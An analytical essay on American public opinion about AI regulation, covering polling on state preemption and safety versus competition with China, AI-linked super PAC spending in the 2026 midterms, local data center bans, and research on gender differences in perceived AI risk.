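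The questions describe different policies. A single national policy suggests that federal rules would replace state ones, while the moratorium question mentions only the loss of state rules. Someone who wants Congress to pass one strong law could consistently favor TechNet's proposal and oppose the moratorium.

The AI Policy Institute's question shows how many people may think this way. Besides the 16% who would bar state rules, 50% would allow them only until there is a federal law, and 20% would allow them with no such limit. Lobbyists on either side can truthfully count the 50% as support. That group and the 16% make up 66% who would apparently accept federal rules in place of state ones at some point, which is not far from TechNet's figure. The institute publishes a total of 70%, combining the 50% and the 20% who want states to be able to act now.

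TechNet's respondents answered "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". The announcement also reports that 67% thought a "patchwork" of state laws would make it harder for the United States to keep up. "Patchwork" implies that the laws don't fit together, and "block" implies that someone is obstructing the states. TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation both hired the polling firm Morning Consult and got results that suited them, so the choice of questions probably matters more than the choice of pollster.

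In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI. Respondents opposed it by 57% to 19%, almost the same as in June. Some may have objected to putting an unrelated measure in a defense bill rather than to the measure itself, but the similar result in June suggests that this made little difference.

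In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) examined whether supporting preemption would lose politicians votes. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies presented each respondent with a hypothetical congressional candidate whose party and position were chosen at random. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost appeal even among Republican-leaning voters. In strongly Democratic states, Republican-leaning voters favored such candidates. The position probably caused the difference, since it was randomly assigned, but Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

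They also defend the survey against suspicion of bias by noting that several respondents complained it was too favorable to AI companies. This isn't strong evidence of neutrality, because people with intense feelings are the most likely to leave comments.

People are less certain when the questions are more neutral. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but 33% weren't sure. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a poll that offered more choices. Voters split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% for the president. The industry's share is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 24% preferred company-led standards. A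 question that offers only the federal government and the states gives no option to people who hold this view.

### Safety against the lead over China

The Trump administration's main argument against strict rules is that they would let China catch up, and people seem to agree when asked only about China's progress. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a race. But respondents did not have to give anything up for it, so the ratings don't show how much danger they would accept to keep American leadership.

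Americans give safety a higher priority than competition with China when they rate the two goals separately. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did, but majorities of both parties considered human control highly important.

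When voters had to choose in the Fox News poll, about eight in ten favored careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file, so it doesn't depend on volunteers. The question gave a benefit for each option, which is fairer than asking about either alone, but it mentioned no drawbacks. A voter could choose careful development while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

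In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. A majority did, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, though more of them still wanted it than didn't. The article gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unclear.

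An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, found a more lopsided result, but its wording was also more slanted toward caution. TIME reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

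The institute's June 2026 poll suggests that voters care about both national security and AI safety. As the main goal of AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. But 69% also preferred more safety review to helping companies develop AI quickly. Competition with China may still reduce support for some rules. Of the eight measures the poll presented with arguments for and against, shared international safety standards drew the least support, and the argument against them was that China would go on developing AI without restrictions. Even so, 55% of voters supported the standards and 26% opposed them, and Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%.

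Trump's voters are more divided when asked only whether AI development should pause or continue. The Blaze reported that in the September 2026 Politico poll by Public First, 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development to reduce risks and 31% wanted it to continue. The split was 44% to 40% among 2024 Trump voters, compared with 58% to 28% among people on the left. Many Trump voters therefore disagree with the president. The overall 48% lies between the 21% who chose a ban over standards and the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation, so campaigners who cite public support for halting AI should say what the alternative was.

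None of these polls gave respondents a probability that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% risks much less by choosing safety than someone who thinks it is 50%. The majorities for caution may therefore reflect a belief that the United States would probably keep its lead anyway, as much as a low appetite for risk.

### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's poll

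Sponsors can also choose the drawbacks they attach to each option. In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, accused Blue Rose Research of presenting Democratic campaign messages as public opinion. Blue Rose had asked 6,594 people whether the government should put workers or technology companies first. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), it reported that 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for companies to innovate, even if AI eliminated American jobs.

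ITIF objected that the question is framed as a conflict between workers and companies and leaves out evidence that new technology raises living standards over time. The complaint is reasonable, because the downsides of the two options were far from equal. Most people would lose little if technology companies earned less, but many could lose a job. However, when ITIF quoted the pro-company option, it omitted the stated benefit, "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI", which made the question look more one-sided than it was.

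Two of ITIF's other charges are weaker. It argues that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy rigged for the elite, but the question about a rigged economy came from a December 2025 survey and the one about workers from a different survey in March 2026. ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried a balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, while promoting the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Blue Rose printed both results and wrote in the heading above them that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF doesn't mention another question, about AI's long-term effect on society, which 18% answered optimistically and 39% pessimistically.

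ITIF's criticism is stronger for the end of the presentation, where Blue Rose compares how well different videos increase support for Democrats. One sample script includes the warning that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure. Testing such a video measures how well a frightening claim persuades people, not what they thought before they heard it. This is a good reason to be careful with Blue Rose's advice about public demand for "bold, populist" solutions, but it doesn't invalidate people's answers in other surveys.

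### How much risk the public would accept

Choosing a policy differs from stating a limit on risk. No published survey seems to have asked the public what maximum risk of catastrophe it would accept. Pollsters have instead asked how likely a catastrophe is, how dangerous AI seems or how fast it should develop.

A person's risk estimate and policy preference can sometimes be combined to set bounds on their limit, meaning the highest risk they would accept. Respondents to the survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. They then chose whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Someone who answers 10% and wants to accelerate apparently accepts a risk of at least 10%. If they instead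 want an indefinite pause, their limit may be below 10%, but they could also want the pause because of unemployment or some other harm. People who want to slow down are even harder to place, since they may think a slower pace would bring the risk within their limit. The slider for the probability also started at zero, which may have lowered some estimates.

*Support for AI Development* (2024) instead measured general attitudes to risk by asking respondents to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Scores for supporting further AI development were, on average, about 0.2 higher for each extra point of willingness. This doesn't show whether risk-takers would accept a 1% or a 20% chance of extinction.

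Ratings of danger don't provide a limit either. In a British survey for Public First (Dupont, 2023), the existing technology that people rated most like advanced AI was nuclear power, which 31% called very dangerous and 27% somewhat dangerous. Yet Britain has nuclear power stations, and people can consider them dangerous and still want the electricity.

Without a direct measure of how much risk voters would accept, nobody can tell how firm the majority for mandatory standards is. Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and Chloe puts it at 0.1%, but neither would accept more than 1%. Both might choose standards over a ban, Ana because she expects standards to make AI safe enough and Chloe because they seem like a precaution with little downside. If experts then announced that standards would reduce the risk only to 2%, Ana should switch to the ban, and so should Chloe if she believed them.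 Ben, who would accept 20%, would have no reason to switch. The polls don't show how many voters resemble each of them.

A better survey would have to describe the benefits as well as the danger, because the acceptable risk depends on both. It could ask some people whether they would go ahead at a risk of 1 in 10 and others at 1 in 1,000, so that nobody had to come up with a number themselves. If support hardly differed between the groups, that would suggest that people were reacting to the word "extinction" rather than to the stated probability.

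Regulators also need such a limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society must decide how much risk it will tolerate before it can answer "How safe is safe enough?", and that without that decision, AI developers can claim to be safe by standards that nobody can verify. Companies could ask the public themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and one developer scored 0% on it because the evaluators found no sign that it had consulted either.

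## The 2026 midterm elections and the opposition to data centers

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave Americans a chance to act on these opinions, although they could not vote on how much AI risk to accept. Candidates for Congress disagreed about AI rules, and two donor networks, both with ties to AI companies, spent tens of millions of dollars to influence the races. In dozens of towns and cities, people also voted directly on whether to allow data centers.

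### What the two networks want

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its biggest donors include Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. A few months after it began, former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each group has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

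Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but doesn't allow it to spend the money on elections, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). This restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education while other donors pay for campaigns. One of those donors, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

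The two networks disagree less than the labels the press often gives them, pro-AI and pro-regulation, suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, but their positions overlap there too. Carson has fought attempts to block state laws but would accept preemption if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denies that it opposes state laws and points out that it supported New York's AI law, the RAISE Act.

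Leading the Future supported that law only after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. Its affiliated nonprofit has also opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The networks therefore differ on how strict the rules should be and on what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding the states. But their positions, mandatory standards and light-touch rules, are next to each other on the range from a permanent ban to unrestricted acceleration. Even Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto condemned any slowing of AI, was funding a campaign for a federal law. The election therefore couldn't show how many voters would support a ban on superintelligence or an absence of rules.

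### Why a high success rate says little

Two days after the election, Bloomberg counted the networks' victories in a report carried by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. It has since lost one of them, in Mississippi, where Democrat Scott Colom defeated Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026). Its final total is therefore 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

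Many of these candidates ran in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 wins even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

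*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side that crypto and AI super PACs backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But that count combines two industries and includes AI groups that disagree with one another. One of the nine losses was in Alabama, where Public First had supported the losing Republican during his primary.

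Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that regulation was unpopular either. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans, in a terrible year for the party. Two Democrats who each wrote one of the strictest state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats.

Donors who want access to members of Congress can still benefit from supporting safe candidates, especially if they mainly want to block legislation, since 41 senators can stop most bills. But the candidates they support may not side with them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

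The spending totals are less certain than they appear in the table. Public First supplied its own figure, and a tracker that Stan cites found only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. State races and general advertising about AI policy could account for some of the difference. Totals that include transfers between committees can also count the same money twice. Of the $52 million that Leading the Future had paid out by October 14, $47 million went to other committees, which then bought advertisements. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts the network's spending on primaries at $27 million. Adding the $10 million for the general election gives about $37 million spent on campaigning.

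### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stricter law than the one Hochul signed. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

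Other sources give lower figures for spending in support of Bores. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of election filings, showed $10.8 million the day before the primary. Sledge later found $21.3 million in total for both sides, which leaves about $13 million for Bores. Late filings probably explain the increase from $10.8 million to about $13 million, but they may not explain the remaining gap with the higher figure.

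The candidate who beat Bores also wanted AI regulation, so his defeat is poor evidence that Manhattan Democrats objected to it. His supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so the result also doesn't show that the $8 million spent against him made him lose. Leading the Future may have cared as much about influencing other legislators as about defeating Bores. According to Sledge, the AI super PACs follow the example of the crypto industry's Fairshake, which used a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules. A legislator who expects a strict AI bill to attract $8 million in hostile advertising may write a weaker one, even if such advertising rarely decides elections.

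The attack also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman canceled a second planned donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had endorsed a slowdown in September, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meanwhile, Brockman, the company's president, had been one of the largest donors to the network, which wanted lighter rules. This shows that OpenAI's leaders were supporting different policies, but it doesn't prove that the company was insincere, because Brockman gave his own money.

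In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Trump had chosen for the race. White and NDTV Profit put the spending at about $4.1 million, perhaps because they counted fewer committees or stopped counting earlier. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

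Scott Colom's win in Mississippi suggests that a Democrat could overcome a majority as large as South Carolina's without making data centers the theme of the campaign. Trump had carried Mississippi by 20 points, and Colom still beat Hyde-Smith there with a campaign about living costs and healthcare. The comparison isn't perfect, because Leading the Future supported the loser in that race too, so it can't rule out that AI money had become a burden to a candidate. Bores drew that conclusion on election night, calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

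### What voters told the exit polls

NBC News asked voters how much data centers had factored into their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% answered "crucial" and another 33% "major". Most voters, 76%, said they would oppose a new data center in their own community. NDTV Profit adds that two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

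News reports disagree about what the question on voting covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centers, but The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about "AI and data centers". A voter who feared losing a job to a chatbot might call AI, but not data centers, a crucial factor, so it is hard to say how much of the 56% reflects concern about AI itself.

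The figure also looks less impressive beside the answers about other issues. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption, about the same share as for the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick the most important issue, the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy. In September, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) had found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, though this was more than double the share the previous December.

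Voters can consider data centers a crucial factor without changing their vote because of them. About two-thirds of those who called data centers a crucial or major factor were Democrats (Trish, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, 2026), and most Democrats would have voted for their party anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

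### How much of the Democratic victory AI explains

Republicans lost nine Senate seats, and Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026). An investment analyst quoted in The Free Press Journal thought the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

The exit polls mostly suggest other reasons for the result. Only 38% of voters approved of Trump, and about six in ten said he was a factor in their House vote. Most said inflation had caused their family hardship. CBS News (2026) reported that majorities also thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, although the war mattered less to voters than the cost of living. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections even without such problems.

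Campaign spending gives another reason to doubt that AI was decisive. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general election money that backed winners. The figure was 3% for the main Republican Senate super PAC and 2% for Americans for Prosperity Action, a conservative group, but 100% for the main Democratic Senate super PAC. Candidates backed by conservative groups with no special interest in AI also lost almost everywhere, so the defeats of Republicans backed by AI money need no separate explanation.

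Data centers probably won Democrats some votes. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee wrote in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost to Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him over data centers throughout the campaign. The memo came before the defeat, so it wasn't an excuse for losing. Brown won despite $64 million in crypto money spent against him.

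*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) tries to estimate how opposition to data centers affected the vote, using an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centers in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the analysis accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, some people may have turned against data centers because Democratic politicians criticized them and Trump praised them. A single survey can't distinguish this from people choosing Democrats because they opposed data centers.

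Living costs and data centers also partly overlap as explanations, because many people blame data centers for their electricity bills. In November 2025, Georgia Democrats ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after a campaign about rising bills. A voter angry about a power bill in 2026 might have told the exit pollsters that both the economy and data centers were crucial.

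Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then froze data center projects in 2026 and lost anyway. Voters may have doubted his change of position or cared more about other issues. Researchers could estimate how many votes data centers moved by comparing the swing in places with proposed projects to the swing in similar places without them. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that a national swing against Trump explains most of the result and that data centers increased that swing in some states.

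### Where voters can obtain a ban

Although voters can't stop a company from training a model, their town can often refuse to let it build a data center. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said towns "have a right under planning and zoning" to decide that a project isn't appropriate, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers before the election.

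States have acted too. Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new facilities in New York, and Abbott stopped several pending projects in Texas until an audit was complete, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised a full moratorium. This could matter well beyond Texas because the state is due to host about a quarter of the US data center capacity opening by 2030.

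On election day, 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, and voters approved 40 of them. Trackers' totals vary slightly because they include different measures and some results came late. The measures included outright bans, temporary moratoria, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction, while others only advised officials to act. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, voters in 11 municipalities approved outright bans. Bans also passed with 77% of the vote in Edgewater, Florida, which is strongly Republican, and 82% in Alhambra, California, which is strongly Democratic.

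The average margin was 49 points, according to Trish. These votes are much clearer evidence than the congressional results, because people were voting on data centers alone. But the 41 places weren't a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already angered people and someone has organized against it, so the same measure might get less support in a town where no one has proposed a data center.

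The one defeat for opponents of data centers came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a developer had already started work. Local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue and discourage other businesses. Residents could see what they would give up, which many opponents elsewhere may not have been able to do.

A local ban may do little to slow AI, since a developer can build in the next county or another state. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium, which would prevent developers from simply moving elsewhere in the United States. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centers or build new ones abroad, though Trump has threatened to penalize American companies that build abroad. A moratorium on construction would restrict dangerous AI less directly than the treaty that researchers at the Machine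 Intelligence Research Institute want, which would limit training itself.

A national ban is unlikely to pass soon. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will control 56 seats, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. The public is more divided about a national ban than about local ones. In a New York Times and Siena University poll of likely voters in September, 56% supported limits on AI data centers and 38% supported a total ban on further construction, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

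### How many people object, and to what

Most polls in the second half of 2026 put opposition to a nearby data center between 60% and 76%. Support varies more with the wording of the question. When the Times and Siena asked about building AI data centers in the United States in general, 61% were opposed and 34% in favor. When CNBC asked registered voters in October about a data center within 10 miles of their home, 63% were opposed and 13% in favor, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Some people apparently accept data centers as long as they aren't built near their own homes.

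Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in early summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026). Views of AI itself hardly changed over the same months, so growing fear of AI can't easily explain the increase.

When pollsters ask people for their reasons, fear or distrust of AI comes well behind local and environmental concerns.

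| Reason for concern | Researchers' survey, August | Times/Siena, September |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% | 32% |
| Quality of life, or local communities and resources | 15% | 21% |
| Distrust or dislike of AI | 13% | 18% |
| Utility costs | 10% | Not reported |
| AI regulation | Not reported | 10% |
| Local economy and jobs | Not reported | 9% |

These categories overlap. One respondent in the August survey worried that a data center would drain the region's water reserves, which is both an environmental and a local concern. Another wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed. Views about AI may also influence people who give a different reason. In the CBS exit poll, voters who expect AI to help society were more open to a local data center. In the AI Policy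 Institute's wording experiment, support for a local ban fell when the data centers came with AI rules and job protections. Fear of AI is therefore probably the main reason for a minority of opponents and an additional reason for some of the others.

Some of the practical complaints about data centers may be partly mistaken. The causes of rising electricity bills include repairs to aging grids, protection against extreme weather and demand from data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). A ban on data centers would not remove the other causes.

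Opponents' motives also affect what would satisfy them. Trump has said that developers should supply their own electricity and compensate the communities where they build. If they did, a resident worried only about power bills could reasonably drop their objection, but one who feared superintelligence would have no reason to. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence therefore can't assume that everyone who opposes a data center supports a ban.

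People who support AI development can still object to a data center near them. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress prepared rules, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home and 40% would oppose it. Annenberg found that heavy users of AI were more optimistic about it than people who never use it, but about as opposed to a data center in their area. Heavy users can use the same chatbot wherever the computers are, so they give up little by refusing to live near them, and their refusal is almost no evidence of how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

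## Personal risk aversion and attitudes to AI

Economists call someone risk-averse if they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. People who are risk-averse in most parts of life might want strict AI rules for that reason, even if they think AI is no more dangerous than other people do. If this trait strongly shaped views on AI, new evidence about the danger might do little to reduce disagreement over the rules.

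Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tested part of this idea in *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, January 2026). According to Caltech, where one of them works, they used a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov recruited the respondents from an opt-in panel.

### A sure $1,000 or a coin toss

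*Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers measured risk aversion by asking people to choose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so anyone who prefers the sure money is risk-averse. But the question can't show how risk-averse they are. Economists express the degree with a coefficient called gamma, and anyone with a gamma above zero prefers the sure money. Someone who would give up the gamble for no less than $990 therefore gives the same answer as someone who would give it up for as little as $300.

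The researchers also measured exposure, meaning how much AI could disrupt a person's work. They mainly used education as a proxy, assuming that more educated people adapt more easily, and checked the results against measures for particular jobs. Among people without a university degree, women were more exposed than men, largely because of their occupations. Education is a rough proxy because it also tends to go with higher income and more experience of AI.

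Finally, people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages were slightly below the middle of the scale, and the women's was 11% higher than the men's, about the same as the gender gap in attitudes to trade. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* reported that women were 11% more likely to think the risks were greater, which is a different claim that the averages don't support.

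Women chose the sure $1,000 more often than men did, and the researchers concluded that risk aversion and exposure were the main reasons women rated AI as riskier. But men and women who took the gamble rated AI about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the sure money. If women worried more just because more of them are risk-averse, risk-averse men and women should also have given similar ratings. The risk-averse women may have been more strongly risk-averse than the men, which the question would not have shown, or something else may have worried them.

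Job exposure to AI doesn't fully explain the gender gap either. Women saw more risk than men with the same education, and Fortune (2026) reports that they did so whether their jobs were likely to benefit from AI or at risk of automation.

Women may also expect less from AI. When the researchers asked an open question about AI's benefits, women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know. In the formula *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*), a smaller expected benefit lowers the maximum acceptable risk even for someone who isn't risk-averse. The 0-to-10 rating can't separate these explanations, because "risks outweigh benefits" combines how likely people think harm is, how much they expect to gain and how much risk they will accept.

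### When job gains are certain

The researchers then ran an experiment in which participants read about an employer considering generative AI and the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. The researchers varied this chance at random, from 100% down to 30%, and asked participants how much they supported the adoption.

When a net gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported AI adoption about equally. As the chance of a gain fell, women's support fell more sharply than men's. At a 30% chance, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

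Because the researchers randomized the odds, the experiment shows that the odds caused the change in support. They couldn't randomize gender or risk aversion, so the experiment doesn't show why women reacted more strongly. Women might have trusted the employer less, for example, or expected to lose their own jobs first.

Changing the odds also changed how certain a net gain was and how many jobs people could expect. At a 30% chance of a net gain, the company will probably create no net jobs, so even someone indifferent to risk should support it less than at 100%. The outcome is easier to predict at 30% than at 50%, so if people disliked only uncertainty, their support should have been lowest near 50%.

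To isolate risk aversion, the researchers would have had to keep the average outcome the same, as they did in the question about money. They could have compared a company certain to add 10 jobs with one that had an even chance of adding 20 or none. If women's support had fallen more than men's in that comparison, uncertainty itself would be the most likely reason.

The result at 100% still counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI. It is also weak evidence against the idea that they were thinking only of their own jobs, since a company can add jobs overall while cutting clerical ones.

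The experiment has limited bearing on the debate about superintelligence. Participants judged one company's use of AI, which put jobs at risk. They did not judge a ban or the risk of a catastrophe. Their views on government intervention are more relevant to public policy. Women's support for it rose as job gains became less likely, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. But governments can intervene in many ways that fall far short of a ban.

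People also disagree about which AI policy is safe, whereas everyone can see which option is safe in the question about money. Someone who fears a Chinese lead may see an American slowdown as the gamble, so a very risk-averse person could agree with Jay Clayton that the United States has to be first. A person who takes the coin toss risks only their own money, and might be far more careful with other people's lives, or less careful, since others would bear most of the loss.

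### Who supports a ban

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined support for bans directly but didn't measure risk aversion. It used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds. The survey covered 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, with quotas to match the census.

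Bullock and colleagues measured support for bans and for slowing AI development, both on scales from 1 to 7. The bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI. The measures to slow development were regulation and public campaigns. Average support was almost the same, at 4.7 for the bans and 4.8 for slowing down. To measure perceived risk, they averaged people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations.

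The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.

| Factor | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
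| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI together explain 6% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raises this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raises it to 46%. This order understates the importance of perceived risk, because any variation it shares with trust has already been counted under trust. Perceived risk has a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans, so it can account for about 41% of the variation alone, and all the other factors together add about five percentage points.

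Some of this link may come from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, because a worried person would agree with every statement in both the risk measure and the ban measure. The measure of support for slowing down includes one statement worded the other way, which reduces the problem, and its link with perceived risk is indeed weaker. Someone who already wants a ban may also describe AI as dangerous to justify it.

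The simple correlation between trust in government and support for bans is almost exactly zero in Bullock and colleagues' data, although they write that people with more trust in government favor regulation. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, which goes with less support for bans. Trust in government is linked to more support for bans only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally.

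People who used or heard about AI more often were less likely to want to slow it down, but this link disappeared once the analysis included trust. Using or hearing about AI more often initially had no clear link with support for bans. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals, but the difference was no longer clear after the analysis accounted for perceived risk. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, by contrast, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation.

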